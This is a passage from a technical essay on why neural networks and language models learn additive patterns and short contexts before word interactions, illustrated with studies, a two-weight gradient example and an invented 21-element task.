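| six layers | 33 words | still falling at 100,000 steps |

For about the first 6,000 steps, the errors on all the clones fell together, which suggests that the transformer was then learning patterns they all shared. A small GPT model, which predicts the next word, also stopped improving on the simpler clones long before it stopped improving on the more complex ones.

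This is good evidence that transformers learn simple interactions before complex ones, but weaker evidence that they pass through an additive stage, because even the simplest clone of the stories contains interactions between two context words. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling method may have left traces of the original stories in the clones.

In an experiment on artificial sequences with known four-word interactions, a restricted three-layer model first stopped improving at the error of the best additive model. It paused again at the error of the best three-word model, then learned the full rule. A one-layer model never got past the additive stage.

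The pauses follow from how the layers combine. Simplify the two-layer model to one weight per layer, a and b, and one input x. Its output is then

ax + ab²x².

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. If a and b both start at 0.01 and x is 1, a small change in a changes the output about 5,000 times as much as the same change in b, because the effect of b is 2ab, or 0.0002. The additive term therefore grows first. Once a has grown, b begins to grow too, but it starts so small that the error barely falls for a long time.

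### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Larger language models show a similar progression. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov et al., 2025) describes earlier work on five training runs of a small GPT-2. The model's predictions first resembled word frequencies. They then came closest to bigram predictions, which use only the previous word, and later to predictions from two, three and four previous words.

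In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found a small set of a network's parameters, mostly in the feed-forward part of the first layer, that makes bigram predictions by itself. This subnetwork persists long after the full model has started making better predictions, and it resembled true bigram statistics most closely more than two thousand steps after the full model's own bigram stage. Learning about longer contexts evidently adds to the simple predictions without erasing them.

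*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much of the preceding text a model needs to reach 90 per cent of its full performance on a single word in its context. On average, models learn words that need only a short stretch of text earlier, and the delay grows steadily with the length needed.

The length of a context differs from how many of its words interact, though. The six GPT-2 heads that keep a running bag simply add up evidence from about 50 tokens. Recognising "not too bad" takes only three neighbouring words, but their effects depend on one another. A bigram prediction is trivially additive because it uses only one word of context. When a model begins to use two previous words, it could still be adding their contributions. These studies therefore show that models learn to use short contexts first, and only the cloned texts control how many words interact.

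### One interaction worth 5 per cent

A small invented task shows how a learner can do very well while missing a relation completely. Each of 21 possible elements is present in an input half the time, independently of the others. Nineteen are ordinary elements, which each add 1 to the score when present and subtract 1 when absent. The other two, A and B, together add 1 if both are present or both are absent, and subtract 1 if only one is present.

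Each of these twenty terms has a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 20. The nineteen additive terms explain 95 per cent of that variance, and the interaction explains 5 per cent.

| What the learner knows | Average squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20 | 0% |
| one ordinary element | 19 | 5% |
| all nineteen ordinary elements | 1 | 95% |
| these and the interaction | 0 | 100% |

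The interaction between A and B provides exactly as much gain as any single ordinary element, so gain alone would not make a learner find it earlier or later. The interaction is harder to find because A has no average effect without B, and B has none without A, so neither stands out on its own. The learner also has 210 pairs to consider among the 21 elements.

Gradient descent also delays learning of the interaction. Suppose a network has one weight for each ordinary element, starting at 0, and represents the interaction as the product of two weights that each start at 0.01. Let one unit of time be how long it takes an ordinary weight's distance from its correct value to shrink to 37 per cent of what it was. After 3 units, the ordinary weights have reached 95 per cent of their correct values, but the interaction has reached only 4 per cent of its correct value. After 6 units, the interaction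 has reached 94 per cent.

An ordinary test barely detects the difference. A better test holds the nineteen ordinary elements fixed and uses all four combinations of A and B equally often, so that only the interaction varies.

| Learner | Variance explained, ordinary test | Variance explained, balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| additive model | 95% | 0% |
| network after 3 units | 95% | 8% |
| network after 6 units | almost 100% | almost 100% |

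A swap test works in much the same way. The learner must pick which of two inputs scores higher, one where A and B agree or one where they differ. An additive model gets exactly half of the balanced comparisons right, even though it scores 95 per cent on the ordinary test.

The same problem arises when researchers probe language models. The logarithm of a bigram probability splits into two parts:

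log p(word | previous word) = log p(word) + PMI,

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely the pair makes the word. If a word has a probability of 0.001 overall and 0.01 after the word before it, the parts are −6.9 and 2.3, for a total of −4.6. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a probe can partly predict the total by capturing word frequency alone. It therefore also tests the PMI separately.

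### More data, longer training and harder negatives

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what would make a network use interactions.

| Change | If a sum is enough for the task | If interactions are learned late |
|---|---|---|
| more data of the same kind | little effect | more interactions, if data were scarce |
| longer training | little effect | more interactions |
| more examples that depend on the interaction | more interactions | the same interactions, but sooner |

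The case for longer training is clearest in language models, where Rende and colleagues' transformer kept improving on complex clones after it had stopped improving on simple ones. Learning the more complex interactions evidently lowered its training error, though, because predicting a hidden word in a story is demanding. The result does not imply that a network would eventually learn relations that hardly affect its training error.

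Experiments with CLIP suggest that training on ordinary captions might not teach a model to represent roles. A list of words is usually enough to find the right caption in a training batch, and extra training on ordinary captions barely improved CLIP's score on swapped roles. Training with hard negatives improved the score far more, which fits the view that CLIP's original training did little to reward learning roles, although much of the gain came from learning to spot artificial captions. The fine-tuning was also short compared with the original training, so a much longer run on ordinary captions would be a fairer test.

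The invented task shows why hard negatives can matter so much. Suppose only 1 per cent of the training inputs contain just one of A and B, and the rest contain both or neither. The interaction then explains about 0.2 per cent of the variance. If the share of inputs with just one rises to 50 per cent, the interaction explains 5 per cent, more than twenty times as much, even though the rule is the same.

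More data could help in either case, so testing whether it helps is a poor way to tell the explanations apart. If the scores are noisy, a learner needs roughly twenty times as many examples to detect an effect worth 0.2 per cent as one worth 5 per cent. For the same reason, a few hundred genomes may be too few to detect interactions between genetic variants. Rende and colleagues cite a study of artificial languages by Cagnetta and colleagues (2024), in which transformers learned relations over longer distances when given larger training sets. Like the studies of context length, that study is more directly about distance than about the number of interacting elements. More data would not necessarily help a graph network that should ignore its edges, because training favours small weights however many examples the network receives.

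The two explanations may also overlap. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might just learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be the frequent ones in most data. The invented task separates simplicity from frequency, because the interaction is exactly as valuable as each ordinary element but still takes about twice as long to learn. That delay depends on assuming that the network builds interactions by multiplying small weights. A real test would be to train ordinary networks on data in which additive terms and interactions are equally frequent and useful, and compare when they learn each.

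A delay can also be harmful. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that some grammatical errors in the language model OPT date from its bigram stage. If neighbouring words strongly favour the wrong form during that stage, the model may learn to predict that form, and later training may fail to correct it. This is still a hypothesis, based on errors that persisted through training. One could test it by removing the misleading word pairs from only the early training text. If the errors then disappeared for good, the order of learning would be their cause, and longer training alone would not have fixed them.
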